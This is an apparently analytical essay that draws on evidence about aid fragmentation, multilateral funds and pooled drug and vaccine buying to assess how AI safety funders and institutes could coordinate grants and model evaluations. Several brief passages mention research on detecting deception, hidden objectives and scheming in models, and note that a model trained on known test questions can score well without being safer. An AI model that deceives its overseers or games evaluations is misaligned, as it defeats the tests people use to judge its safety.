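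*Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* (Knack and Rahman, World Bank working paper 2004, journal article 2007) models how donors hire skilled staff away from governments. A donor needs capable local people to manage its projects, and many of the most capable work for the government. Hiring one helps the donor's project but weakens the ministry on which every other project relies. In the model, a donor hires fewer officials if it owns a larger share of those other projects, or if it cares more about other donors' projects.

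Suppose hiring an official is worth $100,000 to one project and costs all the others $300,000. A donor that owns 10% of the others bears $30,000 of that loss and hires the official, while a donor that owns half bears $150,000 and leaves the official in the ministry. The small donor would also hold back if it valued other donors' losses at 30% of its own, because it would then count $81,000 of their $270,000 loss, for a total of $111,000.

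Knack and Rahman tested the model with ratings of bureaucratic quality in aid-receiving countries between 1982 and 2001. Quality declined more where aid was more fragmented, and also where a smaller share of it came from multilateral agencies, such as the World Bank, which spend money from many governments. Knack and Rahman made the generous assumption that a larger multilateral share meant donors cared more about one another's projects.

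Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2009), in *Aid with multiple personalities*, studied economic growth in 112 developing countries from 1960 to 1999. They estimated that a country with median fragmentation would grow one percentage point faster than one at the 75th percentile. They attributed part of the difference to corruption, which was more common where there were more donors.

This effect is surprisingly large. An economy that grows by 3% a year for twenty years ends up about 22% larger than one that grows by 2%. Dividing aid among donors seems unlikely to make that much difference by itself. Fragmented aid is most common in poor countries, and whatever keeps a country poor may both slow its growth and attract donors.

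Such estimates can depend on the statistical method. In a later analysis of sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2017, aid did less for growth where fragmentation, as measured by the index, was higher. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used an instrumental variable, a technique that tries to isolate changes in fragmentation that growth did not cause.

*Does aid fragmentation affect tax revenue dynamics in developing countries?* (2022) covers 90 countries between 2000 and 2020 and estimates that more fragmented aid reduces the tax that governments collect. Officials who spend their time on donors' projects may have less time to collect taxes. But governments that are bad at collecting taxes also need donors more, and statistical methods can only partly separate the two explanations.

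### When more donors helped

Han and Koenig-Archibugi (2015), in *Aid fragmentation or aid pluralism?*, found a different pattern for child survival. They studied donors of health aid in 110 low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2010. Countries with a moderate number of donors did better on child survival than those with few or many. They argue that several donors bring different views of what will work, which helps a government choose better policies. With too many donors, the burden of dealing with them presumably outweighs this benefit.

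*The social network of international health aid* (2018) supports the argument about different views with data for the same number of countries and the same years. It measures how central each country is in the network linking donors and recipients. More central countries had better child survival, even after allowing for how much health aid they received. This evidence is indirect, since nobody observed a government hearing a good idea from one donor and rejecting a bad one from another.

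In 2017, Kai Gehring, Katharina Michaelowa and two colleagues compared the effects of aid fragmentation on several outcomes, using several measures of fragmentation. Carlitz and Ziaja summarise the results as showing that fragmentation was bad for growth but good for education. With a newer sample of countries, Gehring and colleagues did not find the damage to bureaucracies that Knack and Rahman had reported. According to GlobalDev, a blog on development research, the lack of a lead donor lowers growth, but a large number of donors does not. A country with one dominant donor and thirty small ones would therefore suffer little from having so many donors. AI safety resembles that country because Coefficient Giving supplies roughly half the money.

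Using data on 152 countries from 1995 to 2014, Carlitz and Ziaja found that child mortality fell faster in countries with more health donors, by about ten percentage points in those with at least ten. Government was also slightly more effective where more donors funded governance, meaning work on institutions such as courts, parliaments and budget offices. Ten more of these donors corresponded to a rise of 0.1 on an effectiveness scale from about −2.2 to 2.0.

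Within countries, the result for health was the opposite. Child mortality fell in every Nigerian state and every district of Sierra Leone, but it fell more slowly where there were more health donors. In the local data, fragmentation seemed to benefit governance, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

Carlitz and Ziaja explain the contrast by distinguishing projects with fixed targets from efforts to improve how a government works. A health donor usually has to show how many children its project treated. When several such donors work in one district, they compete for the same nurses and contractors, and none is responsible for the district as a whole. Nobody knows in advance how to make a budget office work better, so a government benefits from having several donors with different suggestions.

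A 2010 survey of 4,100 Nigerian civil servants partly supports this explanation. In federal medical centres, the share of staff who reported a lack of good contractors was under 20% in states with three health donors and 30% in states with eight. Staff in states with more health donors also reported more pressure to move their projects. But in states with more governance donors, officials across the government reported less pressure over contractors and project design.

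The medical figures come from only 16 centres in 15 states, and the researchers tested twelve questions. If the answers were independent and donors made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 46%. One of the significant results also contradicted the theory, because staff in states with more health donors were less likely to say they had no control over their organisation.

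Donors may also concentrate in districts where children are hardest to reach, in which case mortality would fall more slowly there even if every donor were helping. Carlitz and Ziaja controlled for income, conflict and urbanisation, but acknowledge that they could not establish cause and effect.

In Afghanistan, the effect of having several donors depended on the amount of aid. Child, Wright and Xiao (2021) found in *Aid Fragmentation and Corruption* that aid from a single donor strengthened local institutions, but that this benefit disappeared when many donors worked in the same place. When the amount of aid was moderate, however, having several donors helped. According to SKKU, the South Korean university that publicised the research, the team combined records of more than 30,000 projects in 330 districts with household surveys by NATO. Comparing districts gives much finer detail than comparing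 whole countries, but the findings may not apply elsewhere because few places resemble wartime Afghanistan.

In a 2025 draft, Sager and Tobin argue that the capacity of local government explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies. This is plausible, since a capable official can compare donors' offers and refuse some of them, while an overworked one may accept them all and then fail to manage any.

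### Costs that are easy to describe and hard to measure

The most familiar complaint about fragmented aid is repeated reporting. The developing countries with the most aid projects have over 2,000 in a single year. If each project needed four reports, officials would write over 8,000 a year, or about 32 every working day. A single report shared by all donors would reduce this work, but researchers have found no good way to measure by how much. Donors publish their administrative costs, which differ somewhat from the costs of dealing with recipients, and recipients rarely record their own costs.

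Responsibility becomes diffuse when each donor has only a small share of a country's projects, which is also why small donors poach staff. Suppose better supervision costs $1 million and adds $5 million of value across all the projects. A donor with half the projects gets $2.5 million of that value and has reason to pay for the supervision, while a donor with a tenth gets only $500,000, less than the cost, and waits for somebody else to pay. With ten such donors, each can also blame the others when the projects disappoint.

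Competition among donors might work in the recipient's favour. GlobalDev points out that donors preached competition to poor countries for years, then decided it was harmful among themselves. Having more donors gives a government more bargaining power, but it also makes donors less demanding when they choose and monitor projects. There is also evidence that competition makes donors more selfish, since donors with a larger share of a country's aid tie less of their aid to purchases from their own firms.

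A second donor should also provide insurance against the first one leaving. Suppose a donor typically pays 20% more or less than it planned. If four equal donors are each this unreliable and their errors are unrelated, their combined payments will typically miss the plan by only 10%. But Betteridge and Howes (2014), in *Does fragmentation make aid unpredictable?*, describe research in which fragmentation made aid less predictable. The suggested reason is that donors like to be visible in many countries, which may leave them with little commitment to any one of them. In the example, four donors would be no more predictable than the original single donor if fragmentation doubled each one's typical error to 40%.

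Having too few donors can also be a problem. An OECD paper on aid sectors developed a "monopoly index" to find countries where one donor has too much power. Such a country may have little paperwork and a clear plan, but it has no other donor to turn to if that one is wrong.

### Does aid work better when governments pool it?

Donor governments can give aid directly or hand it to a multilateral agency that pools it with other governments' money. Supporters of multilateral aid expect less political interference and more expertise. Supporters of bilateral aid expect closer supervision and more money, since voters prefer to fund programmes their own government controls.

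In *Relative Effectiveness of Bilateral and Multilateral Aid on Development Outcomes*, Biscaye, Reynolds and Anderson (2016) reviewed 45 statistical studies that compared the two kinds of aid. Thirteen favoured multilateral aid, nine favoured bilateral aid, thirteen found no significant difference and ten had mixed results. The results depended partly on what the studies' researchers had expected to find.

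| What the researchers expected | Found bilateral better | Found multilateral better | Mixed | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral better | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multilateral better | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Mixed results | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No stated expectation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Of the 21 studies whose authors expected one kind of aid to do better, eleven confirmed the expectation and only one found the opposite. The studies with no stated expectation were evenly split. Some researchers may have predicted correctly because they knew their countries well. But researchers can choose countries, years and statistical models in many reasonable ways, and it is easy to stop looking once the answer seems right.

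Biscaye and colleagues discuss two researchers, Ram and Headey, who began with the same 56 countries and a similar model of growth. Ram concluded that bilateral aid raised growth and multilateral aid lowered it. Headey added more recent years and compared growth with aid from an earlier period, and found that both kinds raised growth, with multilateral aid having about twice the effect. When Headey accounted for donors' political motives, the two were about equally effective.

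The findings also varied by location. All three studies of small island states favoured bilateral aid, but none of the seven on sub-Saharan Africa did. However, the islands got nearly all their aid from bilateral donors, so there was too little multilateral aid for a fair comparison.

Recipients do not seem to mind much whether aid is bilateral or multilateral. In an experiment with more than 3,000 Ugandan citizens and over 300 members of parliament, people responded to the two in much the same way. Overall, the evidence from aid gives little support for expecting pooling to improve results in general, though it does not show that the choice never matters.

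### Bilateral control inside a common fund

Another problem with the comparison is that much "bilateral" aid passes through multilateral agencies. Official statistics count money as multilateral only if the donor puts no restrictions on its use. If a government gives the World Bank money only for schools in Kenya, the statistics count it as bilateral, even though the Bank does the work. By this definition, 31% of aid in 2014 was multilateral ($42.6 billion of $137.2 billion).

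Donors can earmark the money they give to an international organization, which means restricting how it can be used. At the World Bank, they usually do this through trust funds, which are separate accounts with their own purposes and agreements. A trust fund can have one donor or several. The Bank's governing board decides how to use its general funds, but donors to a trust fund can choose the topic, the country and sometimes the kind of project before the Bank receives their money.

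Earmarking appeals to donors because they can use an agency's staff while keeping much of the control they would lose by pooling their money. AidData's *When does multilateral development finance provide better value for money?* explains that governments that pool their money have to negotiate a common policy, while bilateral aid lets them pursue their own commercial and foreign policy aims.

A few donor restrictions need not change how a fund spends its money. Suppose five donors each give a fund $20 million, and its manager plans to spend $50 million on schools, $30 million on clinics and $20 million on roads. If one donor insists that its money go to schools, the manager can keep to the plan by taking the other $30 million for schools from the remaining donors. But if four donors insist on schools, at least $80 million must go there, which leaves at most $20 million for clinics and roads.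 Those four donors have then decided how to spend four-fifths of the money, even though the fund still has a single manager.

Canada's small restricted contribution to the Alignment Project is like the first donor's. If most backers had restricted theirs, the call would have become a set of national programmes with a shared application form. Contributors to a common fund could prevent this by limiting how much of the money can be restricted, but some donors would then give less or stay away.

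Earmarking can also bring back the paperwork that pooling should remove, because each account may need its own agreement, budget and reports. Trust funds can add to fragmentation even when several donors share them. *Consequences of Donor-Induced Fragmentation* (2019), a practice note from the Institute for State Effectiveness, warns that trust funds which spend outside a government's budget split public spending further. Even if one such fund replaces ten donor projects, it is another budget that the finance ministry does not control.

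Reinsberg (2025) argues that the best choice among bilateral, multilateral and earmarked aid depends on how well the work suits the multilateral agency's procedures and on whether donor governments have trouble making their promises credible. Tight restrictions do the most harm where staff need to adapt. This would apply to much research, because teams often learn in the first six months that their plan was wrong.

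### The Paris Declaration

In 2005 donors and recipient governments agreed to the 56 commitments of the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness. They promised to divide the work among themselves according to what each did best and to use common arrangements where they could. The OECD's committee of donor governments then criticised members in its regular reviews for spreading their aid across too many countries.

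The average number of donors per recipient country rose anyway, from 20 in 2004 to 30 in 2013, according to Carlitz and Ziaja. In health aid, donors made some progress on joint assessments of national plans, but they made less use of recipients' own financial systems. Nigeria set up a forum for health donors and tried to assign them to different regions, but duplication continued.

The concentration of aid may have improved more than the number of donors. *Aid fragmentation and development outcomes in Sub-Saharan African countries*, which covers 2000 to 2019, describes a significant recent decrease in the fragmentation of bilateral aid to the region. It uses the Theil index, which measures how unequal donors' shares of the money are, so fragmentation could have fallen even if the number of donors rose. Nobody knows how much of the decrease the Declaration caused, or whether fragmentation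 elsewhere would have grown faster without it.

The Declaration was weak because it neither penalized donors for staying in crowded countries nor paid them to leave. When a donor leaves, the recipient and the remaining donors save time, but the departing donor loses visibility and influence there, so each donor wants the others to leave. A similar promise among AI safety funders would have the same flaw unless it came with something that changed each funder's incentives, such as Lightcone's rule for splitting bills.

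### From ministries to research groups

Much of the harm from fragmented aid arises because all the donors to a country deal with the same government. Research funders, however, can divide a field without sharing grantees. Suppose ten equal funders support twenty organisations. If each funder is the sole funder of two organisations, the fragmentation index is 0.90 for the whole field but zero for each organisation, because each has only one funder. If each grant requires one annual report, the organisations write 20 reports a year. If every funder instead pays a tenth of every organisation's budget, the field's index is still 0.90, but the organisations write 200 reports a year.

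The index for a whole research field is therefore a poor guide to how much paperwork its researchers do. To estimate that, funders need to count how many funders each grantee has.

Research groups can also refuse funding more easily than governments can. A ministry of health may feel unable to turn down a badly designed clinic, since patients need treatment and a refusal might offend an ally, but a research group with other money can refuse a small grant with burdensome conditions. Economists have suggested that recipient governments should tax donors' separate projects to cover the trouble those projects cause. Grantees could similarly charge a funder for any report that differs from their standard one.

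The comparison with aid holds much better for competition over skilled people, because experienced researchers are scarce and good judges of research may be scarcer. If the Alignment Project lost its second round because staff left the UK AI Security Institute for Resolution, the loss fell on the project's backers and applicants, not on Coefficient, which funded Resolution. Under Knack and Rahman's model, we would expect Coefficient to be more cautious when a new grantee hires from its existing ones, because the loss would then fall on work it also funds.

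Variety is worth more in research than in most aid. If one of five research methods works and its inventors publish it, everybody can use it, including the teams whose methods failed, whereas one excellent clinic out of five helps only the community it serves. The aid finding that fits this best is that more donors seemed to help with governance, where nobody knew the right method. But that finding rests on correlations, and the local evidence for it is weak.

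The case for sharing procedures is stronger than the case for merging budgets. Across Cambodia's provinces, aid fragmentation made no measurable difference to infant mortality, but health was better where donors used common arrangements in programmes they jointly supported. AI safety funders could adopt one application form and one annual report without agreeing on which grants to make. Pooling money makes more sense when everyone needs the same product and can tell whether it works, because less variety is lost.

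## Buying together: medicines, vaccines, computing and model testing

In pooled procurement, governments agree on a specification, add up the quantities they need and negotiate one price. Peru and Paraguay can do this for measles vaccine because both need the same product and can check that it works. Members of a buying pool choose what to buy and each receive what they paid for, whereas donors to a common grant fund let a manager decide what their money supports.

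A joint purchase replaces many negotiations with one, and a supplier may accept a lower price to win a larger order. It can also give a small country access to manufacturers that would not bid for its business alone. But the buyers have to wait for one another and accept a specification that may not suit them all. If they choose a single supplier, a fault in one factory can leave them all short of supplies.

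### Medicine prices under joint buying

Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020), in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*, studied purchases of 40 medicines in seven countries, mostly between 2015 and 2017. In Serbia, South Africa and the Philippines, public bodies bought some medicines through a central contract and others separately. They sometimes used both methods for the same medicine, so the economists could compare its prices within one country and year. Central buying cut prices by an estimated 15% after adjusting for differences between brands and for how governments chose which medicines to centralise, compared with about 40% before those adjustments.

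The saving also depended on competition among suppliers. Dubois and colleagues measured concentration by the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. The saving disappeared when this sum reached 46%. Two equal suppliers give a sum of 50%, so central buying saved nothing in a market with only two equal suppliers. The threshold is uncertain, because it was 87% before the adjustment for governments' choices.

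All of this pooling took place within countries. *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) also examined pooling between countries. It compared three ways of pooling with buying directly from the manufacturer, using records of over 39,000 purchases in 106 countries from 2007 to 2017. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, paid for all the purchases.

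| Who pooled the orders | Price | Share of orders arriving late | Time from order to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Global Fund, across countries | 20% lower | 28 percentage points lower | 114 days longer |
| United Nations agencies, across countries | 13% lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| National medical stores, within a country | No clear difference | 35 percentage points lower | 39 days shorter |

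Direct orders took 132 days on average, while orders through the Global Fund's pool took about eight months. But the UN agencies pooled orders across countries without any measurable delay. Wang and Zahur think the Global Fund's pool was slower because it encouraged countries to order early, which helped it get volume discounts and let manufacturers plan.

Doubling the size of an order cut the price by only about 2%. Most of the saving came from having one negotiator set the terms for many orders. In an analysis that gave small countries more weight, the Global Fund's pool cut prices by 43% for countries that bought little of a medicine and 22% for those that bought a lot. It also saved more where few firms supplied the medicine (37%) than where many did (20%). A dominant manufacturer can withstand losing one country's business, but not that of dozens of countries at once. National medical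 stores, by contrast, did better with large buyers and many suppliers, which fits what Dubois and colleagues found.

Countries chose how to buy their medicines, so other differences between countries might explain the lower prices. To test this, Wang and Zahur used how a country bought its other medicines to predict how it would buy each one. They still found that the Global Fund's pool cut prices by at least 20%.

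Evidence from countries that stopped using a pool is weaker. *Ensuring access to life-saving medicines as countries shift from Global Fund support* (2019) reports that 21 countries paid more for tuberculosis drugs and tests over two years than they would have through an international pool. Another group of 15 countries ran short of tuberculosis drugs while moving to national purchasing. But some of these countries were also losing aid money, which could cause shortages by itself.

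### The Revolving Fund for vaccines

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) has bought vaccines for countries in the Americas through its Revolving Fund since 1979. In the procedure described by PAHO (2025), each health ministry sends in a yearly plan of the vaccines it needs. PAHO adds up the plans, invites bids from around the world and signs long-term agreements with suppliers. It then sends each ministry a price estimate. Once the ministry accepts it, PAHO places an order that neither can cancel.

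A ministry can pay in advance or use the fund's credit, which it must repay within 60 days of the invoice. PAHO adds 4.25% to the price, with 2.5 percentage points going towards credit and 1.75 covering running costs. A ministry therefore saves money if PAHO's price is more than about 4% below the best it could get alone, even before counting its own staff's time. Members depend on each other to pay promptly, because one country's unpaid invoices reduce the credit available to the rest.

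PAHO's *Stronger Together* (2026) estimates the saving on vaccines at about 50%. For one pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia, PAHO estimates that similar countries elsewhere pay two or three times PAHO's price, and that small ones may pay five to ten times that price. These are PAHO's own figures, without the controls that Wang and Zahur used, so they deserve less weight. But a large saving for small countries is plausible because few firms make this vaccine.

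The fund charges every member, rich or poor, the same published price. *Assessing perceptions of establishing a vaccine pooled procurement mechanism* credits the fund with reducing shortages and making vaccine budgets easier to plan.

A pool can also harm buyers outside it. PAHO's contracts require suppliers to give it their lowest price anywhere. *A win-win solution?* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) explains that this conflicted with manufacturers' practice of charging middle-income countries, including most of Latin America, more than poor ones. Suppose a manufacturer sells PAHO 10 million doses at $15 each. If it offered the vaccine to a poor country for $3.50, it would have to give PAHO the same price and lose $115 million, so it might refuse to sell to the poor country.

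### Paying for a vaccine only if it arrives

Donors helped poor countries get pneumococcal vaccines through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to subsidise a product if somebody supplies one that meets a set standard. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation together committed $1.5 billion. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran the scheme.

Manufacturers that joined had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, which Gavi and the receiving countries paid. Donors added another $3.50 for each of the first doses. The target was 200 million doses a year, and each manufacturer's share of the $1.5 billion matched the share of the target it agreed to supply. The first two manufacturers, GSK and Pfizer, each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million, enough to subsidize about the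 first 64 million of its 300 million doses.

The donors did not have to guess which company would succeed, and they would have paid nothing if none had. Manufacturers gained some protection against the risk that, once they had built a factory, buyers would push the price down to little more than the cost of production. The price limit stopped manufacturers from taking the subsidy and then charging poor countries more.

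The scheme is weaker evidence that such promises lead to inventions, because both companies were already close to having a suitable vaccine. It mainly tested whether they would build enough capacity to supply poor countries. Competition later pushed prices well below the limit. In 2023, low-income countries could buy a newer Indian vaccine for $1.50 a dose, while the two older ones cost $2.75 and $2.90, according to *Inequitable Distribution of Global Economic Benefits from Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination*.

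AI safety funders could make a similar promise for a method that reliably detects deception in a model. They would have to offer a lump sum instead of a subsidy per dose, because anyone can copy a published method for free. If an attempt costs $6 million and has a 30% chance of success, a team needs a prize of at least $20 million to break even on average. A $6 million grant would cost the funders the same on average, but they would have to choose the team and accept the risk of failure. With a prize, the team takes that risk, which a small non-profit usually can't afford.

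Writing the standard is the bigger obstacle. Doctors can measure whether a vaccine produces antibodies, but researchers have no agreed way to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. A team might win the prize with a method that works only on the examples in the test.

### What safety researchers could buy together

Much of what safety researchers need is more ordinary than an invention.

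| Purchase | Who can supply it | Possible gain from buying jointly | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Several cloud companies | Lower prices for small groups | Projects need it at different times |
| Access to an unreleased model | Only its developer | More power to negotiate terms | The developer can refuse everyone |
| Evaluations | A few specialist teams | Paying once to design a test | Everyone relies on the same test |
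| Red-teaming | Specialist firms and individuals | A larger and more varied team | Some findings are too dangerous to share |
| Security for offices and computers | Many firms | Vetted suppliers on standard terms | Each site has different weaknesses |

Buying computing is most like buying an ordinary medicine, since several companies sell much the same service, but access to an unreleased model has only one possible supplier. Evidence from medicine purchasing suggests that one institute would have little bargaining power over that supplier and a large international group might have more. However, drug companies want to sell their product, while an AI company may not want outsiders to test its model at any price.

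Evaluations are expensive to design but cheap to run again, so they are good candidates for sharing. The same cost structure can also raise the price a pool pays. Dubois and colleagues discuss earlier theoretical work on buyers facing a single seller. In that work, buyers pay more together than separately if each additional customer costs less to serve than the last.

Suppose a firm needs $800,000 to design a test and $100,000 to run it for each customer. Two institutes each value the results at $1 million, and buyer and seller split the gain from any deal equally. If the institutes negotiate separately, each assumes that the other will buy, so that serving one more customer costs the firm only $100,000. Each pays $550,000, for a total of $1.1 million. If they negotiate together, they have to count the full cost of $1 million, and they pay a total of $1.5 million.

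The separate buyers pay less because each leaves the design cost to the other. But if designing the test cost $1 million, their $1.1 million would no longer cover the firm's total cost of $1.2 million. A firm that foresaw this would not design the test. A pool would pay $1.6 million for results worth $2 million to its members, so the firm and the members would both gain. Joint buying may therefore matter more for getting a test made than for lowering its price.

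Buyers can also share a contract without ordering the same things. South Africa's provinces keep their own budgets but buy most of their medicines through 13 or 14 national contracts, which require no minimum order. AI safety institutes could similarly agree on prices, security rules and publication rights with several testing firms, then each order only what it needs.

### Who buys model tests now

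The UK AI Security Institute does much of its testing with its own staff and hires outside specialists for some of it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation relies heavily on agreements with AI companies to test their models. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for the most capable models, has relied more on ordinary procurement. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for different risks.

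No public record shows any two of these bodies sharing a testing contract. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but they did not pool their purchasing.

SecureBio's virology test comes closest to a joint purchase. The AI Safety Fund's donors paid for it together, and regulators can use it without having contributed. The EU AI Office similarly stands to benefit from the tests for manipulation that Founders Pledge is paying FAR.AI to develop. Such gifts are useful, but an office that depends on them gets the tests it needs only if a donor shares its priorities.

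A full joint contract would require governments to reconcile their procurement laws and secrecy rules. One institute could more easily write a contract that lets the others order the same work at the same price. That institute would not have to wait for the others, and they would save most of the cost of writing their own tenders.

### NVIDIA's gift of computing

CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that Nvidia promised on 14 October 2026 to give British researchers computing worth $50 million a year for five years. This is a donation from one supplier, and no group of buyers combined their needs or negotiated the terms.

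NVIDIA restricts the computing to research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for British researchers in general, and the rest will support Imperial College London and two research labs: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. NVIDIA will pay for the computing through cloud companies in its partner programme, and those companies must host it in Britain.

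NVIDIA has not said who will allocate the computing among researchers, how to apply or how much the three named recipients will get. When it announced the gift, it had not yet settled which cloud companies would take part, what equipment they would use or what the commercial terms would be.

Those terms will determine how much the gift is worth. If an hour on an advanced chip counts as $2.50, then $50 million buys 20 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips for a year. At $5 an hour, it buys half as much. A pool of buyers with $50 million in cash could ask several companies to compete on price and could choose another manufacturer's chips.

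One year of the donated computing is worth more than the whole Alignment Project, but like the Amazon credits in that project, it can't be spent on salaries. If a typical researcher could use $100,000 of computing a year, Britain would need 500 researchers to use it all. Other funders could make the gift more valuable by hiring some of them.

NVIDIA also has an interest in the results. It plans for some of the research to use its software for running AI agents securely, and researchers who find a serious flaw in that software may worry about losing their computing. A research council or an independent panel could protect them by allocating the computing instead, provided NVIDIA could not overrule it.

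### One evaluation or three

Suppose institutes in three countries want to know whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation costs $900,000 to design and $100,000 to run, plus $50,000 for the contract. If the institutes buy jointly, each also spends $40,000 to agree on what to buy. Any single evaluation has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability that the model has.

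The last column of the table shows the results if half of this 20% comes from a weakness that all evaluations share, for example because nobody has thought to question the model in a particular way.

| What the institutes buy | Total cost | Chance that all miss the danger, if errors are unrelated | Chance with a common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three evaluations, separately | $3.15M | 0.8% | 10.1% |
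| One evaluation, jointly | $1.17M | 20% | 20% |
| Two different evaluations, jointly | $2.22M | 4% | 11.1% |

Buying one evaluation together saves the institutes almost $2 million, or 63%, but one team can no longer catch what another missed. A single shared test is also easier for developers to target, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it safer.

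Buying two different evaluations jointly still saves $930,000 compared with three separate ones and keeps most of the protection. The second evaluation costs $1.05 million. If one model in ten has the dangerous ability, then in 1.6% of all models the second evaluation catches a danger that the first missed, so it is worth buying if missing the danger would cost more than about $66 million on average. With the common weakness, that figure rises to about $118 million, which is still small compared with the damage a biological attack could do.

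More evaluations also produce more false alarms. If each evaluation wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, three independent evaluations will produce at least one false alarm for about 14% of them. The institutes should therefore agree beforehand on how to investigate conflicting results. Otherwise, the most worried institute may delay a safe model, while the least worried ignores a real warning.

Separate contracts do not guarantee independent results either. Few teams can do this work, and three institutes that don't consult each other might all hire the same one. They would then spend $3.15 million for essentially one opinion. If they bought jointly, they could require two teams with different staff, questions and methods.

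## Which research is funded twice and which is left out

Institutes that buy tests separately can end up hiring the same team, and funders that choose grants separately can end up backing the same team. Published grant lists make it easy to spot a team with several funders. It is much harder to tell from them whether two teams are doing the same work, and they don't show problems that every funder ignores.

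### Organisations with several funders

The AI Safety Fund made 11 grants in its 2025 round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88. FAR.AI, SecureBio and the University of Toronto are on both lists. LawZero has money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, so at least four organisations have grants from more than one of these four funders.

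| Organisation | Grants for a particular project | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | AI Safety Fund: the gap between models' safety and what adversaries can do | SFF, $919,000; Coefficient, sum unstated |
| SecureBio | AI Safety Fund: whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | SFF, $754,000 |
| University of Toronto | AI Safety Fund: how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents; Alignment Project: guarantees about groups of agents | SFF, $101,000 for one research group |
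| LawZero | Alignment Project: Scientist AI | Coefficient, sum unstated |

FAR.AI is a clear case of co-funding. Its grant from the AI Safety Fund pays for one study, while SFF's money can go to anything FAR.AI does. SFF also made $719,000 of its $919,000 a matching pledge, so FAR.AI could receive most of the money only if other donors gave too.

SecureBio is harder to judge, because SFF's general support could pay staff for the same hours as the AI Safety Fund's grant. A budget showing which grant pays each salary would settle the question, but neither funder's announcement includes one.

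Toronto comes closest to duplicated research, because both of its project grants concern groups of AI agents. The Alignment Project's grant went to Zhijing Jin, and SFF supports the university's "Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety". The AI Safety Fund and SFF do not name researchers in their lists, so an outsider can't tell whether the three grants support one team or three. Even if it is one team, an experiment on sanctions and a theorem about agents' behaviour could make each other more useful.

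LawZero's funders are certainly paying for the same research programme, since Scientist AI is its main work. The Alignment Project normally gives at most £1 million, which is about 0.6% of what Canada and Germany later promised. Losing that grant would now make little difference to LawZero, and one of the 41 shortlisted teams that got nothing could have used the money. But the Alignment Project chose its grantees seven months before the two governments announced their funding, so the overlap was due more to bad luck than to poor coordination.

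The SFF grants to FAR.AI, SecureBio and the Toronto group total $1.77 million, about 5% of the round. SFF could have wasted at most that much on work the AI Safety Fund had already covered at these organisations, and it probably wasted close to nothing. Jaan Tallinn gave to the AI Safety Fund and was SFF's only funder in 2025, so he supported all three through both funds.

### Similar research under different names

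Different organisations can also duplicate each other's research. The AI Safety Fund supports Apollo Research's monitors for scheming, and Coefficient supports Redwood Research's work on AI control. These projects may be closer in subject than SecureBio's two grants, but someone looking only for shared grantees would miss them.

Such a search can also produce false matches. Ashgro, a charity that receives money on behalf of other projects, is the recipient of all or part of eight of SFF's 2025 grants. A search that matched recipients by name would count these eight unrelated projects as one heavily funded organisation. It would also add SFF's $1.5 million for SecureDNA to SecureBio's total, because SecureBio receives the money for both.

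The lists also describe grants differently. The Frontier Model Forum gives a project title for each AI Safety Fund grant, while SFF describes its grants as general support for an organisation or programme. Two of SFF's grantees, MATS and AI Safety Camp, run training programmes in which many small teams work on different subjects, so one has to look at their projects to find out what they study. Garg did this in December 2026 in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collecting project descriptions from MATS, AI Safety Camp and two similar programmes and labelling each with its research themes. A funder could use the same method on its own grantees' projects before choosing a new topic.

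### Crowded and neglected subjects

About 86% of the money SFF recommended in 2025 went to organisations working on AI, and about 7.5% to biosecurity. These are best guesses, because some organisations work in two areas and SFF does not say which part of their work it is funding. The AI share ranges from 82%, counting only organisations that clearly work on AI, to 89%, counting every organisation that does some AI work.

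The category is too broad to show which research gets done. The two largest AI grants went to the AI Futures Project ($2.04 million), which publishes forecasts, and the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million), which polls the public. Neither grant fills a gap in technical research, though both may be excellent uses of money.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical research. Respondents rated each area's importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings.

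Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 out of 25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons scored 20.22, and tests for deception and scheming scored 20.19. Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities.

The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it 5. If one had given it 4, it would have fallen to third place, and a single 3 would have put it below fifth. The survey's organisers also encouraged people to rate only subjects they knew, and had recruited many of them for their well-known papers on those subjects. The ranking therefore partly reflects how enthusiastic different specialists are about their own work.

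The survey's respondents rated eight areas as very important but did not expect $10 million to advance them much. Some involve securing AI systems, for example by controlling access or protecting the supply chain. Others involve understanding a model's internal reasoning or extracting the knowledge it contains. A funder that gives $10 million a year cannot do much about these areas alone, but several such funders could, through a common fund or by agreeing to support one large project.

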